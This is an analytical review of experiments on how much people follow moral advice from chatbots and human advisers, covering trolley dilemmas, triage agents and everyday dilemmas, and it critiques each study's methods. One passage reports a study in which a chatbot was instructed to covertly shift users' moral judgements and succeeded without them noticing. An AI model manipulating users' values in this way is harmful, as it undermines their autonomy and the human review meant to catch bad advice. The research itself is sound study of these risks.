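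On a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (an average of 5.66 against 5.15 on a scale up to 7) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). An average of about 121 people marked each moral question about the AI as not applicable, compared with about 45 for the human expert. Many participants apparently thought it made no sense to ask whether an AI was sincere or had integrity.

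Despite their moral doubts, participants rejected the AI's recommendations about as often as the human's. Over the four decisions, they chose something else 52%, 55%, 39% and 38% of the time with the AI, and 50%, 49%, 46% and 43% of the time with the human. Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasise the last two decisions, in which people relied on the AI more, but the average rejection rates over all four were 46% for the AI and 47% for the human. It is also puzzling that a gap of six percentage points in the second decision was reported as not significant and a gap of five in the fourth as highly significant, although the same people made both decisions.

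Participants saw the recommendation before they chose, so these percentages don't measure how often people reversed a decision. The study does show that people can doubt an adviser's morals and still use its recommendations on a moral question, perhaps because they see part of the question as a calculation. The cadets' dilemma also included numbers, and several of those who followed the robot said that they had simply chosen fewer deaths.

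### What three months together changed

Knowing an adviser might make people trust it more, or teach them when to doubt it. Tossell and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they had no comparison group of cadets who first met the assistant at the dilemma, and they acknowledge that the effect of the three months is unclear. The cadets also gave their initial judgements at the end of that period, so those judgements could already reflect the assistant's influence. That influence was probably small, since the judgements favoured compromise, as in earlier research on a similar dilemma, and were much the same in both groups.

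The cadets' written explanations show no obvious bond. After months of working with the robot, some cadets found it useful for intelligence but did not trust it for advice. One cadet with a human assistant could not remember who the assistant was.

In the Tolmeijer study, by contrast, a few minutes may have been enough to change how people responded to an adviser. Between the first and fourth decisions, rejections of the AI's advice fell by 14 percentage points and rejections of the human's fell by seven. The researchers suggest that people came to rely on experts who had made no grave mistakes. If so, people could come to trust an adviser on ordinary cases and keep trusting it when a recommendation deserved more scrutiny.

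Cadets may also respond differently from other people. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were harder to mislead about aircraft than civilians were, and the cadets in this study had training in ethical decision-making.

### Health workers and a triage program

People with professional experience do not always resist automated advice, especially when they are short of time. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven Dutch health workers assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

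Participants first sorted 16 patients alone and then worked with a software agent under three arrangements, always in the same order. In the first, the agent advised the participant. In the second, it took the routine cases and left those that raised a moral conflict to the participant, who could overrule this division. One participant missed the second arrangement because of technical problems. In the third, the agent decided every case itself, using rules based on the participant's answers to a questionnaire about moral priorities, and the participant could only watch.

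When the agent advised them, participants took its agreement as confirmation that they were right, and many took its disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed that the agent reflected what doctors in general would do, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the researchers had based its advice on the choices of ten people who were not medical experts and who had faced no shortage of beds when they chose.

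Participants seldom read the agent's explanations, and one said that the text took too long to read. When they did open an explanation, the most common reason was that they disagreed with the agent. They said afterwards that the explanations were useful. This evidence comes from interviews with seven people, and van der Waa and colleagues did not count how often participants changed their decision after disagreeing with the agent.

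The same team then ran a larger experiment with 21 people from outside medicine, reported in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). Participants first worked alone, then with the agent in the same three arrangements, whose order varied. A medical expert judged which decisions complied with the triage guidelines. Participants complied least when working alone, more when the agent advised them and most when they divided the patients with it, though practice may account for some of the improvement over working alone. When the agent decided everything, compliance did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

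Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though they could not intervene in one of them. The health workers in the earlier study had noticed the loss of control and disliked it. The two results may not conflict, because the samples were so small, but a reviewer's sense of control is evidently a poor measure of whether they have it.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also asked participants whether a patient's age, sex, profession or marital status should affect who gets a scarce bed. They then scored each decision from −1 (against the participant's stated values) to +1 (consistent with them). The average was close to zero in every arrangement, including −0.02 when people worked alone, so stated values did not predict choices even without a machine's advice. The researchers suspect that a questionnaire misses the emotional side of moral values.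 The severity of patients' symptoms may also have outweighed the factors in the questionnaire. The mismatch between stated values and choices is a further problem for the idea of a moral rebound, which relies on taking one answer to an unfamiliar dilemma as the cadet's own values.

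## Contradictory chatbot advice on the trolley problem

The cadets heard one assistant recommend opposite courses in turn, following a script the researchers had written. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, instead used opposite recommendations from a real chatbot and showed each participant only one. On the harder of two dilemmas, most participants in each group agreed with the advice they had read, whether it was for or against sacrificing a life.

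### Two dilemmas and six answers

In the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, someone has to push a large stranger into its path to save the five. Utilitarians tend to accept the sacrifice in both versions, since the death toll is the same. Kantian ethics rules out pushing the stranger because it uses a person as a means of stopping the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

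On 14 December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT, released two weeks earlier, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against, and the researchers kept three of each. They call the advice random, but the differences in wording may have affected which answer they got. Either way, the advice was inconsistent rather than misaligned, since nobody had designed it to steer users toward a particular answer.

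A week later, 1,851 US residents took a five-minute online survey. Each read one of the dilemmas with one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read that the same answer came from a "moral advisor", with no mention of a chatbot.

The table shows the results for the bridge dilemma and for the 2025 follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, which reports the percentages for both.

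| Source of the advice | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument (2023) | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral adviser, with an argument (2023) | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument (follow-up) | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument (follow-up) | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Advice also shifted judgements about the switch dilemma, but Ostermaier told Jørgensen (2023) in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* that it influenced judgements about the bridge dilemma more.

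Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. That is a fair reading of the switch results (p = 0.62). In the bridge dilemma, the gap was 17 points smaller with the ChatGPT label, though still 38 points, and the difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.054). The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to roughly 34 points, so the label may have weakened the advice's influence somewhat.

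### Did participants notice the influence?

Asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% of participants said yes. This could be close to the truth. With a gap of 38 points, at least 38 people in 100 would have followed whichever advice they received. By chance, about half of them would have received advice that matched what they would have thought anyway. That leaves 19 in 100 whose judgement the advice reversed, so about 81% would have said yes if everyone knew their own mind perfectly.

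The researchers argue that participants underestimated the advice's influence. Participants said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers used these replies to infer each person's unadvised judgement, keeping the original answer for those who said yes and reversing it for those who said no. Because advice was assigned at random, the groups should have held much the same views beforehand. If people could recognise the influence and subtract it, these hypothetical judgements would not differ between the groups. They differed in all four comparisons (two dilemmas, two adviser labels), always in line with the advice. The gap was significantly smaller than in the actual judgements only for the bridge dilemma with the moral adviser.

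About as many participants reported a changed judgement as one would expect, but many of them cannot have been the people whose judgement the advice changed. "Underestimate" is therefore perhaps not quite the right word. Participants seem to have been unable to tell whether the advice had affected them, which is not surprising if they had never thought about the trolley problem before and formed their view while reading.

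Participants were more likely to think the advice had influenced others than themselves. While 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice, only 67% thought the other participants would have. In addition, 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

People can also fail to notice deliberate persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and rated them again. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. Participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing than a control chatbot that did not shift judgements.

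### Advice as a way out of a hard choice

One might expect ChatGPT's arguments to have done the persuading. The follow-up, with 1,269 participants, tested this by removing the argument from some of the advice. Bare advice from ChatGPT opened a gap of 54 points on the bridge, compared with 43 points for advice with an argument. Arguments made no difference to advice from a supposed moral adviser either. (Absurd arguments are another matter, because they can make advice less persuasive than no argument at all.)

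If neither the argument nor the adviser's standing explains why people followed the advice, relief might. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant to decide and that advice lets them stop deliberating. In the version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, they write only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". On this account, chatbots make the escape available to anyone at any time but are not especially persuasive.

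This reasoning works by elimination, and it does not rule out every other explanation. The case for pushing is that five lives outweigh one, which is already clear from the dilemma, so a written argument may add little that participants had not thought of. Participants may also have taken the advice as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, or as a sign that a respectable person could hold that view.

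If advice brings relief, a choice should feel easier with advice than without it, but the trolley experiments did not settle whether it does. Wolff (2026) tested this in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg dissertation, with over 1,000 participants, most of them students. They faced nine dilemmas with advice from ChatGPT, advice from a human expert or no advice, and rated how easy each decision felt on a seven-point scale. Advice did not make the decisions feel easier overall, and it made the hardest ones feel about a third of a point less easy. People with advice also did not feel less responsible overall.

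These results are evidence against relief, but they are not decisive. The averages combine people whose advice agreed with their leanings and people whose advice contradicted them, and only the second group faced a new conflict. Someone who is grateful to hand over a decision might also still call it hard.

### Who was left out of the analysis

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for their 2023 experiment but analysed only 767 (41%) of them. After making their judgement, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice was, and the researchers kept only those who got both right. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the results, but the results come only from people who could identify both the advice and its source.

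The 38-point gap applies to people who had read the advice and remembered it. If the advice had no effect on the other 59%, the gap among everyone would have been about 16 points (0.41 × 38), which is arguably the better estimate for users who skim.

The rule could also have exaggerated the effect among those who remained. Suppose participants skipped the advice, judged the dilemma for themselves and, when asked what the advice was, guessed that it agreed with them. Those given advice for the sacrifice would pass the check only if they approved of the sacrifice, and those given advice against it would pass only if they disapproved. Judgement and advice would match perfectly among those who passed, even though the advice influenced nobody. Probably only some participants guessed like this, but excluding people based on a check they take after the advice can create a difference between the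 groups, even when participants are randomly assigned.

The dilemma was also hypothetical. Participants earned $1.25 for judging whether an act was right, no one was in danger, and they faced no follow-up questions. A reviewer who has to sign a decision about a real person has more reason to resist the advice, and often more information to judge it by. At a seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea", drawing also on their experiments with untrustworthy algorithms. The trolley experiment alone supports the narrower claim that people are easy to sway when they have no settled view, no stake in the decision and nothing to check the advice against.

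### Judgements that did not move

Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiment had no group without advice, so it could not show which of the two recommendations had shifted people's judgments. Ikeda (2024) included such a group in a study in Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. First, 111 people judged both dilemmas without advice; 50.5% thought it right to divert the trolley, and 22.5% thought it right to push someone in front of it. Another 1,814 people then each made one decision after reading advice written by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert.

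Advice moved judgements about the switch in both directions. It had no significant effect on judgements about the bridge, whatever it recommended and whoever had supposedly given it. With more than 100 people in each group, the sample was large enough to easily detect a gap of 38 points.

Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change judgements that rest on strong negative feelings, such as horror at pushing someone to their death. Ikeda's other tasks are evidence against another explanation, that advice works mainly where opinion is evenly split. That explanation would fit Ostermaier's hunch, in the interview with Jørgensen, that uncertain people are easier to influence. But when participants chose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30, only 21.6% of those without advice picked the man, nearly the same share as approved of pushing. Advice to pick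 the man raised the man's share, so advice can influence people even when opinion is unevenly split.

Advice to pick the female surgeon had little effect, though most people already preferred her. In a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, participants followed an expert's advice to take the money now but not the same advice from ChatGPT. They did follow ChatGPT's advice to wait.

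Ikeda also found that people who dread making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answer, whereas trust in AI made no difference. This apparent support for the relief explanation is uncertain because Ikeda measured change by asking participants what they would have chosen without the advice, and the 2023 experiment gives good reason to doubt such reports. People who dread wrong decisions may just be more willing to say that advice swayed them.

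The best evidence on reversals comes from another of Wolff's experiments, because it recorded an initial judgement. Participants decided, read two sentences of advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and then marked on a sliding scale which option they now favoured. On the bridge, the advice contradicted 134 people:

| Initial judgement | People whom the advice contradicted | Reversed |
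|---|---|---|
| Do not push | 103 | 5 (4.9%) |
| Push | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |

The overall reversal rate was 15/134, or 11%, far below the 58–67% in the drone study. If nobody changes their mind when the advice agrees with them, these figures imply that 27% would favour pushing after advice to push and 16% after advice not to, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 38 to 55 points in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues.

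Wolff argues that even people who kept their choice moved slightly toward the advice on the scale. The published comparison does not establish this, because it includes only people whom the advice contradicted. Those advised to push had initially opposed pushing, and they ended up more opposed to it than those advised not to push.

Wolff's participants may have been harder to sway because they had to commit to an answer first. Commitment cannot be the whole explanation, since Ikeda's participants had not committed to an answer and still did not change their judgements about the bridge, while the drone operators had committed and usually gave way. Differences between countries, or the filter in the 2023 experiment, may also matter. Until someone repeats the original experiment with an initial judgement and without the filter, its reversal of the majority view on the bridge is a weak basis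 for predicting how often people abandon a firm moral view. The evidence is stronger that advice can tip opinion on an evenly divided question like the switch.

### How newer versions answer

Krügel and colleagues report that by the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT no longer gave a verdict on the dilemma. Researchers can still get one by demanding a yes or no through OpenAI's programming interface. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and pushing the stranger in none. o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2% and pushing the stranger in 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues saw a shift toward utilitarian advice as models become better at reasoning.

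*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) showed that much of this depended on the wording. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o endorsed pulling it 14% of the time and mostly refused or evaded the question. When the prompt described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it endorsed pulling the lever 99–100% of the time. The three other OpenAI models tested also nearly always endorsed it under these two wordings.

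The models still disagreed about the bridge case. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing under any wording, while the reasoning model o3-mini's rate of endorsing it rose from 2% to 71% when the prompt described the scenario. GPT-4o's rate of endorsing the lever fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers ten more recent frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas, and reports that the form of a question still widely biases the verdict. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it.

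Himmelreich thinks that a uniform default, like the one in the switch dilemma, may be more worrying than a gradual turn toward utilitarianism, because it reaches every user and does not vary with the details of the case. Contradictory advice at least pushes users in different directions. The 2023 figures for the bridge dilemma, taken at face value, imply that 44% of people would approve of pushing if half were advised for it and half against it, compared with 63% if ChatGPT advised everyone in favour.

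## Good, missing and absurd reasons in moral advice

On the trolley problem, advice without an argument influenced people about as much as advice with one. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether this also holds for ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise for money, and what happens when the reasons are absurd. They conclude that people follow a chatbot's recommendation unless they notice something obviously wrong with it.

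Many philosophers think it is worse to defer on moral questions than on factual ones. Someone whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a priest said so does not understand why it is wrong, and so has no way to work out what to think about leather. Deference can also weaken human review in practice. A reviewer who defers will approve bad advice as long as it looks normal, even when the argument for it would not convince a reviewer who weighs reasons.

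### A promise to an uncle

In the researchers' main example, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas like this one, each followed by four sentences of advice. Each participant read either only advice for the altruistic choice (keep the promise) or only advice for the self-interested one (take the $300). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what they thought should be done on a slider from −50 (self-interested) to 50 (altruistic).

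People who read self-interested advice answered 13 to 15 points closer to the self-interested end than people who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than ChatGPT did not significantly change this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 versus 51 out of 100).

The published estimates are too imprecise to support Landes and colleagues' description of the two advisers as equally persuasive. The gap under one label could be anywhere from about 13 points larger to 9 points smaller than under the other, so the study could have missed a large difference in persuasiveness.

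The second study, with 490 people, is more convincing. Participants first gave an initial judgement about the laptop or about a used car. They then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI. This was GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to give some people useful answers and others useless ones. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Afterwards, all participants read sensible-looking advice from the first study about their original dilemma and gave a second judgement.

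The table shows how far answers moved toward the altruistic end (+) or the self-interested end (−), as the published regression implies.

| Chatbot's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After self-interested advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 | 24 points |
| Nonsensical | +11 | −18 | 29 points |

People who had read nonsense rated the quality of the chatbot's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the others. Yet they followed its final advice at least as much as the others did. This null result is much more precise than the first one, since the estimates make it unlikely that the nonsense cut the chatbot's influence by more than about a fifth. The size of the influence is less representative, since the researchers chose the laptop and car dilemmas because advice with the AI label had worked on them in the first study. In that study, the advice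 had a significant effect on only three of the six dilemmas.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, so it is surprising that a chatbot could give nonsensical answers without losing influence. The difference may be that Dietvorst's participants had to commit to the model before seeing its next forecasts, whereas people here could read the new advice and judge whether it made sense. They seem to have forgiven the nonsensical chatbot quickly, since one sensible answer raised the average rating of its advice from −33 to about 1.

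### Taking the reasons away

In the third study, 663 people tried the useful version of the chatbot, which then advised all of them to take the self-interested option. Only the text after the recommendation varied. One group read ordinary reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Another group read a neutral retelling of the dilemma, about as long as the reasons. The third group read that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

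A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward self-interest, while one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points toward keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between advice with good reasons and advice with none, and they call the two "just as persuasive".

Judging by the published averages, good reasons may have helped a little. The two groups together moved 8.4 points and the group without reasons moved 6.9, so the group with good reasons must have moved about 10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 point in favour of advice without reasons to 7 points in favour of good reasons, which would have doubled the effect of the advice. The study rules out a much larger benefit, which is informative if one expected most of the advice's effect to come from the reasons.

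The advice meant to give no reasons also contained the main reason. It recommended selling the laptop "for more money" and repeated that the uncle had offered $200 and the online platform $300. Anyone who considered the extra $100 a good reason to break the promise could find it there. The trolley follow-up had the same problem.

The "good" reasons may not have been very good. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the self-interested advice 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The third study used only self-interested advice, so it compared giving no reasons with giving reasons that many people found weak, and better arguments might have had more effect.

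Landes and colleagues did not predict that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this result. If the reasons had only removed the chatbot's influence, people's answers should not have changed. Perhaps people took an absurd argument for the $300 as a sign that no better one existed. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change in every group could be drift. Such drift would not explain the 14-point difference between bare and absurd advice, which is also too large to put down to chance.

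### Is it deference?

Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference, namely that advice has more influence when people think well of the adviser and that a recommendation works as well without reasons as with them. They found only the second. They explain this by saying that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer if it "seems good enough", much as someone might skim AI-written code for anything alarming and then run it.

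This is plausible, but "deference" is an odd name for it, because if people adopt a recommendation because the adviser made it, who the adviser is should matter at least somewhat. In these studies, it apparently mattered little whether the advice came from a philosopher, from ChatGPT or from a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance. The recommendation might instead have drawn attention to the money, made a slightly greedy choice feel more acceptable or led people to guess what the researchers expected. Showing people the same words, but telling them that a computer had picked the sentence at random, would help to separate these explanations.

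Participants' own accounts don't settle whether the reasons influenced them. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they did not shift their judgments significantly further than those who read none.

### Spoken answers with and without reasons

The main evidence that reasons do matter comes from the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, in which a synthetic voice answered sacrificial dilemmas before each participant did. One group heard only the voice's answers. Another also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to double effect, the principle that harm may be permissible as a side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it. A further group heard no AI but joined a video call with six of the researchers' collaborators, who all gave the same scripted answers. Venerina and colleagues report that participants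 who heard the voice give reasons conformed much more than those who heard only its answers (a standardised difference of 0.80), and about as much as those who joined the video call.

The paper defines conformity in two ways, which makes it hard to tell what was measured. One passage defines it as the share of the 12 critical dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the scripted answer. Another defines it as the average distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers derived from the control group, where a smaller distance means more conformity. The reported scores are 1.23 with reasons, 1.56 without and 1.12 for the human group. They cannot be shares, because they are above 1, but they would make sense as distances on the five-point scale in the paper's appendix.

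The second definition has a more serious problem. The researchers wrote the script to oppose the control group's answers. If the "predicted" answers are the control group's, a small distance means the participant resisted the voice. That would reverse the reported result, because the bare answers would have moved people more.

The interviews afterwards support the researchers' interpretation. People who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as badly trained, and one called it "a soulless machine". Among those who had heard reasons, one agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, and another said that choosing would have been harder without it. Participants who followed the AI probably meant what they said. Only 1–3% of spoken answers in the AI groups differed from what people wrote down privately, compared with 56% in the group that faced six humans.

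Even if the reasons did make the advice more influential, people may not have weighed them. Citing the doctrine of double effect makes a machine sound educated, and people might defer to it because of that. A condition with reasons that sounded educated but were irrelevant could have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

The two sets of results may also be compatible. Landes's participants read one recommendation about their dilemma, and advice to take the higher price needs little explanation. Venerina's participants heard a voice go against ordinary morality in 12 dilemmas out of 18. Without an explanation, that looks like a malfunction, the kind of warning sign that Landes and colleagues think stops people from deferring. Giving a reason could have removed that warning sign even if the reason itself persuaded no one. The trolley follow-up counts against this idea, because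 bare advice to push the stranger worked well there, but each participant in that experiment read only one such verdict.

### Flaws that are harder to spot

Very few bad recommendations come with absurd reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested subtler flaws with 800 online participants. Each participant saw an image, a short moral scenario and an AI's step-by-step reasoning to a verdict, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning and left the rest intact.

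| Flaw in the AI's reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4.21 |
| A missing premise or step | 39% | 4.00 |
| An invented detail | 66% | 3.38 |
| A contradiction | 69% | 3.52 |

Some people report errors that aren't there, so the 16% in the top row is the baseline for the other rows. Omissions were by far the hardest errors to notice, even though the question invited people to look for mistakes, a prompt that a reviewer at work may not get. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but did not change agreement with the verdict.

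Participants who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the AI and were less likely to report an error. The researchers infer that people stop checking once they like the conclusion. Noticing an error could also lead people to reject the verdict, which would produce the same correlation. Probably both happen.

Even the flaws that most people caught lowered average agreement by less than one point out of seven. Many people apparently notice that an argument is flawed and still accept its conclusion. This is often reasonable, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but it means that a reviewer who notices a flaw may still accept the advice.

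### Advice against a choice already made

In the laptop study, even people who read good reasons stayed, on average, on the altruistic side of the slider. The experiment in which Wolff recorded initial judgements shows how many individuals changed sides. It had 356 participants and four dilemmas, including the bridge. The table gives the results for the other three, counting only cases in which the advice opposed the person's choice.

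| Dilemma | Initial judgement | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second sacrificial dilemma | Refuse the sacrifice | 91 | 12 (13%) |
| | Accept the sacrifice | 52 | 7 (13%) |
| A neighbour | Altruistic | 97 | 11 (11%) |
| | Self-interested | 48 | 17 (35%) |
| A homeless man | Altruistic | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| | Self-interested | 57 | 14 (25%) |

With the bridge included, people reversed their judgement in 85 of 569 disagreements, or 15%. Whether the advice came from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant made no reliable difference.

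In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's model estimates that 7% of people who had made a self-interested choice switched even when the advice supported it, and 24% switched when the advice opposed it. For people who had made an altruistic choice, the estimates are 3% and 5%, so advice to be selfish changed very few minds. These estimates are lower than the raw percentages in the table, but they can be compared with each other.

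Landes and colleagues found that self-interested advice produced the larger shifts, but the two studies counted different things. Most of Landes's participants began on the altruistic side, so self-interested advice opposed most of them, while altruistic advice mainly matched what people already thought and left them little room to move. Wolff counted only people whom the advice opposed, and only if they crossed the midpoint, which a shift of 10 points is rarely enough to do.

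Wolff concludes that advice in line with social norms (be generous, do not kill) changes people's choices more easily than advice that goes against those norms. The everyday dilemmas support this. In the sacrificial dilemmas, however, the difference comes entirely from the bridge dilemma. In the second one, people on both sides reversed their choices equally often.

### When a human and an AI disagree

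In another of Wolff's experiments, 361 people saw two pieces of advice together, one labelled as coming from an AI and the other, shown with a photograph, as coming from a human. ChatGPT had written both. When the advisers agreed, people tended to follow them. In two sacrificial dilemmas, answers differed by about 24 points on a 100-point scale depending on which option both advisers recommended. In two everyday dilemmas, the difference was about 26 points.

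When the advisers disagreed, participants sided with the AI in 48% of cases and with the human in 47%. In the remaining 5%, they left the slider exactly in the middle. This is good evidence that people had no general preference for a human adviser, since with about 750 decisions, a preference of even ten percentage points would probably have shown up.

Wolff also takes this result to show that AI advice is as persuasive as human advice, which does not follow. With one adviser on each side, every decision counts as following one of them. The researchers randomly assigned which adviser argued for which option, so people who ignored both would still have sided with each about half the time. The result could mean that the two advisers' influence cancelled out or that nobody listened to either of them, and a comparison group without advice would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

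Participants were more likely to side with the adviser whose advice they rated as more helpful. But they gave these ratings after deciding, and Wolff acknowledges that they may have called advice helpful because it matched their choice. In the sacrificial dilemmas, they were also less likely to side with the AI if the person in the photograph was the same sex as they were. This effect was only modestly significant and did not appear in the everyday dilemmas.

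### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

Wolff's participants were given both advisers, but people who consult chatbots usually choose which one to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues had people choose among three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the most popular type of adviser recommended staying at home, on the grounds that sustaining a friendship also means not overextending oneself.

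The other two advisers both recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. Because they split the support for that option, this adviser's 40% share doesn't show that people want an AI that shares their reasons and challenges their decision.

The study also cannot show that the dissenting adviser was popular because of its reasons. That adviser always gave reasons that the participant shared, so people may just have liked hearing the other side. Matching reasons made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the favoured option (31% against 29%). This is consistent with what Landes and colleagues found, although choosing whom to ask is different from changing one's mind.

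The preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. For these tasks, they turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about which one to consult and 38% of choices about which one to let act for them.

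## People who say they distrust moral advice from machines

Park and colleagues observed that people were reluctant to let an AI act, a reluctance that is older than chatbots. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people objected to machines making morally relevant decisions in transport, parole and healthcare, apparently because they thought machines have no inner experience.

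If people are as averse to moral advice from machines as they say they are, human review is a better safeguard than the drone and trolley experiments suggest. A reviewer who already distrusts the machine should be quicker to reject its bad recommendations. The evidence for this comes from ordinary or scripted advice, and none of these studies used an adviser with a hidden aim.

People's objections to a machine depend on the moral role it is given. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI that either checked compliance with moral rules or made moral decisions. Their average preference for the AI was 46.9 in the first role and 34.5 in the second. People considering the decision-making role were more likely to object that every moral situation is different (52% against 33%) and less likely to say in the AI's favour that it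 has no ulterior motives (18% against 35%). A misaligned adviser would serve someone else's aims, so people who value a machine's lack of ulterior motives would lose one of their main reasons to accept it.

### The same advice from a human and an AI

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) makes the strongest case that the aversion extends to advice. It reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance.

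In the first two studies, participants read a dilemma and said what they thought should be done. In one dilemma, a man hiding in a cellar with other people can smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding them. Participants then read a recommendation and a one-sentence principle behind it, either that the greater good comes first or that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Some participants read that the advice came from a trained human expert, and others read that the same advice came from an AI.

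People trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. The table shows these differences in standard deviations of participants' average ratings, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Rating | First study (1,008 people) | Second study (1,030 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | 0.41 lower for the AI | 0.44 lower |
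| Willingness to trust it on other issues | 0.51 lower | 0.50 lower |
| Blame for someone who follows the advice | 0.24 higher | 0.21 higher |

These effects are small to medium. If we picked one person at random from each group in the first study, the one with the human adviser would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Participants trusted the AI somewhat less than a human expert, but they still tended to rate it above the midpoint of the trust scale, so most did not distrust it outright.

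The blame result may matter most for human review, even though it is the smallest. A reviewer who expects more criticism for following a machine's bad advice than for following a colleague's has a reason to check the machine more carefully. (The reviewer might also expect criticism for overruling a machine that turns out to be right, which this study did not measure.)

Advice to sacrifice someone reduced trust in both human and AI advisers. In the first study's raw ratings, this happened only when the killing was the means of saving the others, as with the baby. When the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with one person in it, participants put more trust in advisers who favoured the sacrifice. But 70% of participants favoured it themselves. After Myers and Everett accounted for how much each participant agreed with the advice, advisers who rejected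 the sacrifice were trusted more in both kinds of case.

The second study added dilemmas about helping, such as whether to give money to a malaria charity or towards a guide dog for a child at the donor's son's school. Only 22% of participants favoured the option that would do the most good, and participants trusted advisers less for recommending it. Myers and Everett attribute the lower trust to disagreement with the advice, because the effect disappeared when they controlled for agreement. The published table gives an F statistic of 74.49 and a p-value of 0.861 for this comparison. These values cannot both come from the same test, so the result is uncertain.

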